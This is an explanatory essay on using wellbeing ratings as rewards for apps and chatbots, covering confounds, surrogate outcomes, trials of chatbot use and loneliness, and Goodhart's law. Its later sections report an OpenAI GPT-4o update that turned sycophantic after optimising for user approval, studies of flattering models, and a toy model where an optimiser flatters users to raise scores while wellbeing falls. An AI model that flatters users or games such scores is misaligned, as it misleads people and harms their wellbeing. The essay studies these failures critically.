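For a user who averages 6 and has just given a 3, a correlation of 0.5 makes the expected next rating 6 + 0.5 × (3 − 6) = 4.5, a recovery of 1.5 points without any help. If an app offered a breathing exercise after every rating below 4, the next rating would be higher by about this much on average, even if the exercise did nothing. This recovery is more than seven times the 0.2-point benefit in the running example.

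The rebound can happen within an hour. The first and second answers in Lucas's hour-long interview had a correlation of 0.62. If both sets of answers had the same spread, people who began 3 points below average would have recovered about 1.1 points by the end simply from answering again.

This is a particular problem for an algorithm rewarded for improvement, as PCAR was in the stress study. Suppose the mood app suggests breathing exercises after bad days and a gratitude diary after good ones. Even if neither has any effect, the exercises will seem to raise mood and the diary to lower it. People may also install the app during a bad month, in which case the average user will improve whatever it suggests.

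Mood can also vary with the day of the week and the season. Suppose the user's mood averages 6.5 at weekends and 5.8 on working days. If 60% of the suggested phone calls but only 20% of the suggested walks fall at weekends, calls will seem better by 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 points, even if both work equally well. Longer days could also raise ratings between January and June, and a developer might credit the rise to a new version of the algorithm.

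Zhang and colleagues' second survey took place an average of 362.5 days after the first, which largely avoids comparing winter with summer. But the standard deviation was 88 days, so some people still answered in different seasons. The researchers also could not know whether Character.AI had changed its chatbots between the surveys.

### What random assignment fixes

When comparing two suggestions, the developer can remove all these confounds by choosing between them at random. If the music app plays the song in a random half of moments, then apart from luck, as many of the song's ratings will come from low moments as from good ones. The average is then 5.8 with the song and 5.5 without it, the correct difference of 0.3. The app doesn't need to know which moments were low. Regression to the mean, weekends and the seasons also affect both averages equally.

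The app can use unequal probabilities as long as it records them. Suppose it suggests a walk on 80% of sunny days and 20% of rainy ones. Without a walk, the user's mood averages 7 on sunny days and 5 on rainy ones, and a walk adds 0.3. With equally many days of each kind, the raw averages are 6.9 with a walk and 5.4 without. To correct this, the app weights each rating by 1 divided by the probability of the choice it made. A rating after a walk on a rainy day counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, and one after a walk on a sunny day counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. The weighted averages are 6.3 with a walk and 6.0 without, a difference of 0.3. A developer can therefore learn from the choices of a bandit that records its probabilities, but can't learn in the same way from the choices users make for themselves, because nobody knows those probabilities.

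Micro-randomised trials measure the effect of a brief departure from their schedule, which statisticians call a causal excursion effect. For a mood rating, this is

effect = E[rating with a walk now] − E[rating with no suggestion now]

where E is the average over all the moments when people are available. If the app never sends suggestions while someone is driving, the trial can't show whether they would work then, though this hardly matters if nobody wants to send them.

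For a slower effect, the trial can measure mood over several days. Lin and Qian then define the effect as the difference in mood between one suggestion followed by none and no suggestions. To find the effect of a walk on average mood over three evenings, the app would need days with a walk followed by two days without suggestions. If it sends nothing on a random half of days, only a quarter of walks qualify, and each gets four times the usual weight, which makes the estimate noisier than one for the same evening.

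The estimator does not depend on a correct model of everything else that affects mood, as Lin and Qian prove for yes-or-no outcomes. A bad model of how sleep or work affects the user makes the estimate less precise. With enough participants, the estimate still approaches the true effect, because the random choice is made independently of how the user slept.

Randomisation ensures that every option has some chance of being chosen and that the choice is unrelated to anything hidden that affects later outcomes. But a reliable estimate also requires that one person's suggestion doesn't affect another person's outcome, which randomisation can't guarantee. An app that suggests ringing a friend could easily violate this condition. If both friends use the app, the call may improve the mood of the one who received no suggestion, and the app will then underestimate the benefit of calls.

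### What random assignment leaves in place

Random assignment removes pre-existing differences between the groups, but a suggestion can still change whether people answer, what answer they think is expected, and how they use the scale.

Missing answers can raise the score even when mood hasn't improved. Suppose half of the user's evenings are good, with a mood of 7, and half are bad, with a mood of 4. The user rates 90% of the good evenings and 50% of the bad ones, so the recorded average is 5.9 instead of the true 5.5. This error does no harm if it is the same for every suggestion. Now suppose an overly cheerful morning message has no effect on mood but annoys the user on bad days, so that they rate only 20% of bad evenings. The recorded average rises to 6.5 because more of the bad evenings go unrated, and it would rise in the same way if the app sent the message on randomly chosen days.

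In Zhang and colleagues' study, happier people were less likely to return for the second survey. Each additional standard deviation of wellbeing at the start went with about 27% lower odds of completing it. With only 37% of people returning, the average wellbeing of those who returned would be about 0.2 standard deviations (0.4 points on the app's scale) below the original group's, even if nobody's wellbeing had changed.

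To compensate, the researchers used a Heckman correction, which first estimates each person's chance of returning and then uses these estimates to allow for unmeasured traits that might affect both returning and wellbeing. It works best with information that predicts who will return but has no bearing on wellbeing. The number of tasks people had previously completed on the recruitment site strongly predicted returning, so it may have served this purpose. But no correction can recover the missing answers, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If 30% of the mood app's ratings were missing and could have been anything from 0 to 10, the true average could lie anywhere within a range of 3 points. The developer should at least check whether some suggestions lead to fewer answers than others.

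People may also improve because they expect to, or say they have improved because they want to please the developer. In the first section's equation, a placebo effect raises W, so the user does feel better, though any plausible suggestion might have had the same effect. A wish to please raises only b. Comparing walks with no suggestion can't separate either effect from the benefit of walking.

The usual remedy is an active control, an activity that takes similar time and attention but lacks the ingredient that is supposed to help. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. Both groups had a daily task on a screen, took the same surveys and gave interviews. After 21 days, the groups showed no significant overall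 difference in social health, which includes belonging and satisfaction with relationships.

People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships. It may really have affected them more, but people asked how much an app has affected their lives may also report what they believe about the app. A developer who used their answers as a reward would then be optimising partly for that belief.

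In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a control even closer to the treatment. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to create five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that warmly encouraged a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, so both groups talked to an AI and only the topic differed. The four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

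These trials provide better evidence of cause than the Character.AI surveys, but about a different group of people. Only a third of the participants in the four-week trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. An assigned conversation of five or ten minutes may have little effect on them, while a year of voluntary use might help or harm someone who has few friends.

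The order of questions can also favour one suggestion. Bond and Lang (2018) point out in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that the US General Social Survey asked about general happiness after marital happiness in every year but 1972. This may have changed how much people's marriages influenced their answers about general happiness. Bond and Lang used a version of the data that other researchers had corrected using experiments in which different respondents got different versions of the survey.

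An app can introduce the same problem by asking, "Did you go for your walk?" just before the mood rating. Users who went may feel pleased with themselves for a moment and give a higher rating. If the app asks this only on days when it has suggested a walk, random assignment won't help, because the question always accompanies the suggestion. The developer can avoid the problem by asking about mood first every evening.

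Response shift is harder to avoid. After months of meditation, a user may notice tension they used to miss, and rate an ordinary day at 5 instead of 6 without feeling any worse. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first rated the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people got used to the models. But the gap would also have narrowed if people had started to judge each conversation by the standard of the model they knew. Helpfulness ratings did not change in this way, which makes a general change in how people used the scales less likely.

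Researchers sometimes check for response shift by asking people to rate their earlier state again by their current standards. If the user rated January at 6 but in June thinks it was a 5, a 6 in June is an improvement. This check can mislead because people may misremember January or assume they must have improved.

### Can happiness scores be compared at all?

A higher average score may not mean higher average happiness, even if nobody changes how they use the scale. Suppose the user rates two days with walks at 6 and two days with phone calls at 4 and 7. Walks have the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But comparing these averages assumes that each step on the scale stands for the same amount of happiness. If the step from 6 to 7 stood for as much happiness as the four steps from 2 to 6, the 7 would count as 10, and phone calls would have the higher average, 7 against 6.

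Bond and Lang argue that this uncertainty affects most research on happiness. The ratings show only the order of people's feelings, so researchers have to assume a distribution of happiness, commonly a normal one. If two groups differ in spread as well as in average, another distribution always fits the answers equally well and reverses the groups' ranking.

The reversal works by stretching one end of the scale. Let the user's underlying happiness h have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 after walks, and a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.2 after calls. Now replace h with exp(c × h), which keeps the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The new average is

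exp(c × μ + c² × σ² / 2)

where μ is the old mean and σ the old standard deviation. With c = 1, walks average 2.23 and calls 2.27. Calls are now better, because they produce more of the very happy evenings that the new scale counts so heavily. The order switches at

c = 2 × (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²) = 2 × 0.2 / 0.44 = 0.91

At this value of c, both distributions are less lopsided than the US income distribution, so the assumption is not obviously absurd.

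Bond and Lang applied this method to nine well-known findings, including the Easterlin paradox, that Americans did not become happier on average as their country grew richer. If happiness is assumed to be normally distributed, its average falls slightly as income rises, but so does its spread. If the lowest answers stand for much deeper misery than the normal distribution implies, the smaller spread matters more and the decline disappears (at c = −0.68, where a negative c stretches the bottom of the scale). A statistically significant increase at the usual 5% level requires much more stretching, to about c = −2.25. All nine findings can be reversed, but some require more extreme assumptions than others.

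Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups use the scale in the same way. With only three possible answers, the data can't show whether men are happier than women or just have a lower standard for calling themselves happy. With four or more, the test is possible if one assumes that happiness follows a normal distribution or a stretched version of one. They rejected equal use of the scale in every case they tested.

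The economists Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald defend numerical ratings in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022). They followed tens of thousands of people in three countries and found that those who gave lower scores were more likely to leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods later. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a one-point difference predicted a similar change in behaviour across most of the scale. This suggests that people space their answers fairly evenly. It isn't proof, because the link between feelings and actions might itself be curved, but it makes very uneven spacing less plausible.

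The mood app avoids part of this dispute if it compares each user's ratings only with that user's other ratings, because it then doesn't matter whether men and women have different standards. The spacing of the scale can still matter if one suggestion produces more extreme days than another. But if, for every number from 2 to 10, a larger share of the user's ratings reaches that number after walks than after calls, no change of spacing can give calls a higher average.

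When an app pools data from many users or follows one user for months, scores can also differ because people use the scale differently from one another or change how they use it over time. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, propose asking calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everybody. If people answer them differently, researchers can attribute the difference to scale use and correct the wellbeing scores for it. Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use, some of them related to demographic characteristics, and correcting for these changed the results of some standard analyses.

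The mood app could use the same idea to detect response shift. Suppose it asks the user to rate the same two short descriptions of other people's days in January and June, and the ratings fall from 3 and 7 to 2 and 6. The user seems to be rating 1 point more harshly, so a mood of 6 in June corresponds to a 7 in January. But if each rating has a typical error of about 1 point, as in the experience sampling studies, so does this correction. The app would need around 100 descriptions on each occasion to reduce the correction's error to 0.14 points, which is still more than half the size of the 0.2-point effect it is trying to measure.

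## Does a higher score now mean higher wellbeing later?

A higher score now often doesn't mean higher wellbeing later. In several experiments, people enjoyed talking to a chatbot or felt better straight afterwards, but weeks later they were no better off or were lonelier. An algorithm that learned only from the first reaction would have counted those conversations as successes.

One reason a higher score may not last is that people adapt to many improvements, so their feelings drift back towards the earlier level even though the improvement remains. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2003) followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. Those who married became slightly more satisfied around the time of the wedding, but on average later returned to where they had started. A later paper by Lucas and colleagues found that the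 satisfaction of people who lost their jobs did not fully recover, even after they found new ones. Adaptation therefore depends on the event, so a developer can't correct for it with a single formula.

Suppose the app can suggest a new television series or an evening class. The series adds 0.8 points to the user's mood in the first week, but the effect halves every week. The class adds a steady 0.3 points. The series would score higher in a one-week test, but the class adds more from the third week on. Over twelve weeks, the series adds an average of only 0.13 points.

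Other inputs lower wellbeing before they improve it. Exposure therapy, in which people gradually face what they fear, is unpleasant at first. A difficult phone call to an estranged sister could lower the user's score by two points this evening and still do more for their wellbeing than anything else they do all year.

Waiting for a later score could address this, but the app would get only 12 monthly ratings a year, and each would have to serve as feedback on about thirty suggestions.

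### Thirty suggestions, one score

In computer science, the credit-assignment problem is the difficulty of working out which of many actions produced a result. Suppose an app tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to suggest a walk or a phone call, and the user rates their life satisfaction once, from 0 to 10, after thirty days. In one month the app suggests 18 walks and 12 calls, and the user gives a 7 when the app had predicted a 6.

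The simplest method gives each of the thirty suggestions full credit for the extra point. Under the policy-gradient rule from the second section, with a step size of 0.1, each walk raises θ by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and each call lowers it by 0.05. The net change in θ is 0.3, which raises the probability of a walk from 0.5 to about 0.57. The algorithm makes the same change even if the user was more satisfied because of a pay rise, not the suggestions.

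Over enough months the pay rises average out. Suppose each walk, compared with a call, adds δ = 0.02 points to the monthly rating, and other influences give that rating a standard deviation of σ = 1. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of months needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (δ² × V)

where V is the variance of the number of walks in a month. With thirty coin tosses, V is 30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5, so the app needs about 2,600 months, or 218 years.

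Daily coin tosses are a poor design for this purpose because nearly every month ends up with between 10 and 20 walks. If the app tossed one coin a month and then suggested only walks or only calls, V would be 225 and 87 months would be enough. That is still over seven years, and the estimate assumes that the thirtieth walk in a row helps as much as the first.

Both calculations also assume that a walk on the 2nd of the month matters as much as one on the 29th. If each day could have its own effect, the app would have to compare, for each day, months with a walk on that day to months with a call. With daily coin tosses and the same effect size, this would take about 78,400 months.

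Reinforcement learning algorithms often reduce the problem by discounting, which gives more credit to actions closer to the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, the last suggestion of the month gets full credit and the first gets 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. This makes sense if the effects of suggestions fade, but not if early suggestions started a habit.

Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, found signs of the second pattern in HeartSteps, the activity app. He developed a way to estimate late effects from micro-randomised trials, which until then had mostly measured what happened within minutes or hours of a message. For a suggestion on day t, the effect is

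effect(t) = E[late score if the app suggests a walk on day t] − E[late score if it suggests nothing on day t]

and on all other days the app follows the trial's usual random schedule. To avoid estimating a separate number for every day, a researcher can assume that the effect changes over time along a straight line, which takes only two numbers. In HeartSteps, suggestions sent early in the study had a larger effect on people's habits at the end than those sent later. A discounted reward would have given the early ones the least credit.

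Like the immediate effect, the late effect depends on how often the app makes the suggestion. Qian gives an example in which people tire of suggestions that come in quick succession. Suppose each walk adds 0.05 points to the late score, but every pair of walks on consecutive days takes off 0.03. If the app suggests walks with probability p, the average effect of one more walk (on any day with a day before and after it) is

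0.05 − (0.03 + 0.03) × p

This is 0.02 points if the app suggests walks on half of days, but −0.004 if it suggests them on nine days in ten.

### When an early score can replace a late one

Medical researchers face the same shortage of late outcomes. They often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement such as blood pressure that stands for a later event such as a stroke. The statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for this in 1989. In terms of the app, it is roughly

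E[late score | early score, input] = E[late score | early score]

Once the developer knows the early score, knowing the input must not improve the prediction of the late score. So two users with the same mood this evening should be equally satisfied next month, on average, whether they went for a walk or rang a friend. The condition fails if the phone call also revived a friendship, because this evening's mood then reflects only part of the call's effect.

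One early score rarely captures everything an input does, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early measurements. Researchers first use an older dataset, which contains both the early measurements and the late outcome, to build a formula that predicts one from the other. They then run an experiment, collect only the early measurements, and compare the two groups' predicted late outcomes.

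Suppose older data show that

predicted satisfaction in a year = 3 + 0.3 × average mood + 0.2 × evenings a week with friends

and a new playlist raises average mood by 0.2 points but leads users to spend half an evening less with friends each week. The predicted change is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.04 points. Mood alone would have suggested a gain of 0.06.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Using a year and a half of employment data, they closely estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years. But they tested only one kind of programme and one kind of outcome. The method also requires early measurements to predict the later outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the older data. A developer who uses an optimiser to find new kinds of input has less reason to expect this.

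If the condition fails badly enough, an input can raise the early score and lower the late one, even though people with higher early scores do better later. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose 100 users receive a flattering message and 100 don't. The message puts some users in a better mood, but it also makes all of them a little less likely to ring their friends, which costs each of them half a point of satisfaction later:

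| Group | Early mood of 5 | Early mood of 7 | Average early mood | Average later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 users, later score 5.0 | 50 users, later score 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Flattering message | 30 users, later score 4.5 | 70 users, later score 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

In both groups, users in a good mood later score 2 points higher than users in a bad mood. A model trained on users who did not get the message would predict a later average of 6.4 for users who did. Their true average is 5.9, which is lower than the average without the message. Collecting more early ratings would not reveal the problem, because the early ratings are accurate.

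The paradox can occur without a harmful side effect. Suppose an input raises the mood of 80% of users by 0.5 points, which doesn't change their later scores, and lowers the mood of the other 20% by 1 point, which lowers their later scores by 1 point too. Average mood rises by 0.2 points, but the average later score falls by 0.2.

Doctors learned from heart drugs that a treatment can improve a measure that predicts survival and still increase deaths. After a heart attack, patients with more irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and the drugs reduced these beats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

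### Pinterest's long-term reward

Technology companies already build surrogates for late outcomes, though usually not for wellbeing. Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images, looked for behaviour within a session that predicts whether users keep coming back (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*).

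The researchers took people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and tried to predict who would use it on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% did. Saving images and exploring related ones in depth were associated with this increase. The raw number of clicks was too, but the association became negative once the researchers compared each user's rate of clicking with that user's usual rate. People who see more images click more, so the raw count partly measured how much they browsed.

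One part of the resulting reward adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation, with less weight on later ones. If each save counts as 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, this part is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81 for a recommendation followed by saves at the first and third steps. Another part penalises images that people open for less than a second. These signals arrive within the session, which makes credit assignment easier.

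Wang and colleagues tested the rewards in randomised experiments on the live site and report that engagement and retention improved. This is better evidence than a correlation, and it makes the reward a reasonable surrogate for retention. But retention is only a proxy for how well users' lives are going. Somebody may visit Pinterest four days a week because they enjoy planning a garden, or because they can't sleep. To find out whether using the reward also improves wellbeing, Pinterest would have to run a similar experiment and, some weeks later, ask users in both arms how they are doing.

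### Two to three weeks after the advice

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, did ask people again later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents each talked to the language model GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight groups, people talked to a model about a question concerning their health, career or relationships. These groups covered every combination of three choices: whether the model had extra safety instructions, whether it gave general or actionable advice, and whether it had access to personal information about the participant. The ninth group talked to the model about hobbies and interests. Everyone answered questionnaires before the conversation and right after it, and about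 95% returned to answer them again two to three weeks later. The researchers combined ten instruments, including the WHO-5 and a version of the PHQ, into one wellbeing score.

Of the people who received personal advice, 75.6% later reported following it. The model also gave suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group reported following them. The table shows differences in how much the wellbeing score changed, with 95% intervals in brackets.

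| Comparison | Right after | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice or hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice with access to personal information or hobby chat | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed personal advice or didn't | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed suggestions from hobby chat or didn't | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

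Discussing a personal problem left people feeling slightly worse than discussing a hobby, but the difference was no longer detectable at the follow-up a few weeks later. An optimiser given only the immediate scores would have learned to steer people away from their problems and towards their hobbies.

The lower two rows look better for the advice, but people weren't randomly assigned to follow it. Those who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to take advice and to feel better. The pattern was at least as strong after a chat about hobbies, so it is doubtful that the personal advice was responsible. People who had followed a suggestion also gave higher ratings when asked whether it had made them feel better, by about 1 point on a 5-point scale, but this difference was the same in both groups. A developer who asked only the users who got personal advice would probably conclude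 that the advice worked.

Giving the model personal information raised wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05 compared with advice given without it. This made up for the small deficit from discussing a problem but didn't raise wellbeing above that of the hobby chat group. The researchers also looked for harm that averages could hide. Around 6 to 8% of people moved into the clinical range or got noticeably worse on short scales for depression and anxiety, at similar rates in all groups.

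Every group talked to the model, so the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. Wellbeing rose after the hobby chats and then fell back to roughly its starting level. The rise could be a brief benefit or an effect of answering the same questions twice in an hour. A single conversation is also a small intervention, and regular use might do more good or more harm.

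### Pleasant conversations and loneliness

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik tested regular use in a much larger French experiment. They asked a randomly chosen half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The experiment had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov's Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026).

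The study's preregistered plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), proposed that conversations with an AI might help people sort out their feelings and improve their relationships, or might encourage brooding and replace human company. The results fit the second possibility. People in the conversation group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and they ate dinner alone more often. Yet on average they rated the conversations as pleasant. If a chatbot developer had used that rating as the reward, training would have encouraged the habit that was making people lonelier.

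The effects may be small. Fréget and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, or about 0.12 points on the mood app's scale. They also told people to talk about personal matters every day, whereas ordinary users mostly do so when they want to. Writing about one's worries in a notebook every day could have had the same effect, and the control group had no comparable task. The experiment therefore supports a conclusion about the whole routine but can't show which part of it caused the harm.

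In a Canadian experiment, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another first-year student they didn't know, or writing short journal entries, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with the bot than after writing in the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). But after two weeks, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely. The bot expressed more empathy than the human partners, so neither immediate mood nor a count of empathetic replies would have been a good surrogate for loneliness.

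*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion from a shorter interval. Co-author Julian De Freitas describes the findings in the Harvard Thinking podcast *When lonely hearts turn to AI*. Participants consistently felt less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot than before, over a week of use, and the loneliest felt the most relief. However, participants did not start the next day any less lonely.

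Temporary relief has value, but an algorithm that adds it up can be rewarded repeatedly without any lasting improvement. Suppose each daily chat lowers a user's loneliness from 6 to 5, and it returns to 6 by the next morning. An algorithm rewarded for the change during each chat receives 7 points in a week, although the user is as lonely on the eighth day as on the first. It would receive nothing for a user who made a friend and stopped needing the chats.

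Even practical use of AI may affect loneliness. Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most used AI mainly for productivity. The longer break lowered loneliness by 0.10 (p = 0.03), and two weeks after people resumed using AI, the difference was 0.16 (p = 0.02). A developer who measured only how well the assistant completed each task would have missed this. Both p-values are fairly close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result needs repeating.

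Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with a chatbot for four weeks, varying the topic and whether they typed or spoke. Neither had a significant effect on loneliness. The trial only compared kinds of chat, so it doesn't contradict a finding that chatting makes people lonelier than not chatting.

### Approval as an early score

Chatbot developers have more data on user approval than on any other early score, because users can give it at every turn. In April 2025, OpenAI saw how optimising for approval can go wrong.

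On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company says it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

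Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher on the main reward alone, but if the developer adds the two rewards with equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.3. The order reverses whenever approval gets more than half the weight of the main reward.

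OpenAI released the new version after its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. In an earlier post, it had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users' early approval favoured a model that OpenAI soon judged to be worse, though OpenAI did not measure whether anybody's wellbeing fell.

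Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what flattery does to people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science*. They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

In one kind of experiment, people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a reply that either took their side or challenged them. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to be sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. With the imagined conflicts, the differences were 62% and 28%. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies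 as about 9% better in quality and were 13% more willing to use such a model again.

A developer who compared the two versions by participants' ratings or their intention to use them would therefore have chosen the one that made people less inclined to reconcile. But willingness to apologise is also an early score. Cheng and colleagues did not follow people for long enough to see whether their relationships suffered, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

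Experts' approval might be a better early score than users' approval, because experts are less likely to reward flattery. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models for counselling on nearly 14,000 prompts from 118 cases. A reward model passes an item if it scores the counsellor's original reply above a subtly flawed one. Three licensed practitioners chose the original in 86%, 92% and 94% of a sample of 200 pairs, so professionals largely agree on which reply is better. But their agreement doesn't show that clients who receive the preferred replies get better, and some of the cases came from simulated clients, who have no later symptoms to measure.

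### Trials with lasting improvements

Early approval can also be followed by benefit. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot trained on expert-written therapeutic dialogues. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or join a waiting list.

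Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Four weeks after the treatment period ended, the falls had grown to 7.9 and 4.2 points, so the advantage had lasted. Users also rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist. In this case, a developer who relied on users' approval would have judged the chatbot correctly.

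Attention and the expectation of getting better may explain part of Therabot's advantage, because it was compared with a waiting list rather than an active control. Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This is weaker evidence than the Therabot result, since regression to the mean could also produce such a fall in loneliness.

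The trials also differed in their participants and chatbots. Therabot's users had symptoms that could improve, and the chatbot followed methods that therapists use for those symptoms. Most people in the British and French experiments had not been diagnosed with such symptoms and talked to general-purpose assistants.

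## Why does harder optimisation pull a score away from wellbeing?

A score that matches wellbeing in every early test can stop matching it under harder optimisation. At first, the easiest way to raise the score may be to improve the person's life. Once the easy improvements run out, other ways of raising the score may be easier, and the person can end up worse off than with less optimisation.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

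Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The better-known wording about measures and targets comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways such a regularity can collapse.

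The regressional form is the selection on noise described earlier, where the suggestion with the highest average rating probably owes part of that rating to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls it the easiest form to beat because statistical methods like shrinkage correct for it.

In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the input into a range where nobody has checked the relationship between score and wellbeing. Suppose an app has data on walks of 10 to 30 minutes, in which each extra minute adds 0.02 points to the score. A straight line fitted to these data predicts that a four-hour walk will add 4.4 points more than a 20-minute one. A straight line is too simple a model here, but the relationship itself can also change. For example, a user might fit half an hour a day with a chatbot around their friendships, but four hours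 a day might replace those friendships.

The causal form occurs when the optimiser changes something that correlated with wellbeing but did not cause it. Users may write longer diary entries on good days because they have more to write about. If the app rewards long entries, users will write more without having better days. The app could also change the score directly, for example by starting the rating slider at 8 instead of 5.

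The adversarial form involves someone else with a different goal. If a developer pays freelance writers according to the mood ratings that follow their messages, a writer can earn more by asking users to give a 10. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The forms often occur together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes the classification, objecting that the adversarial form is too broad to be useful and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because purely random error weakens the relationship between score and wellbeing but doesn't make it collapse.

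### Two ways to spend effort

A small model shows how a score can be perfectly accurate and then fail. Suppose the app can spend its effort on improving the user's life, for example by finding an evening when a friend is free, or on warming the answer, for example by flattering the user just before the rating. Let a be the effort spent on life and b the effort spent on the answer. The gains in wellbeing and in the score are

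W = 2√a − 0.2b

M = 2√a + 0.5b

Because of the square root, improvements to the user's life get harder to find. The first unit of effort adds 2 points, and the fourth adds only 0.54. Each unit spent making the answer warmer always adds 0.5 points to the score, but it lowers the user's wellbeing by 0.2 points, perhaps because the flattery makes them less willing to listen to their friends.

The optimiser chooses the split with the highest M. Effort put into life raises M at a rate of 1/√a per unit, and effort put into the answer raises it by 0.5 per unit. The two rates are equal when a = 4, so the optimiser puts the first 4 units into life and the rest into the answer.

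| Total effort | Spent on life | Spent on the answer | Score M | Wellbeing W | Best attainable W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 16 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 24 | 4 | 20 | 14 | 0 | 9.8 |

With 9 units, the score is higher than ever, but wellbeing has fallen from 4 to 3. The same effort could have raised it to 6. With 24 units, the user is no better off than without the app.

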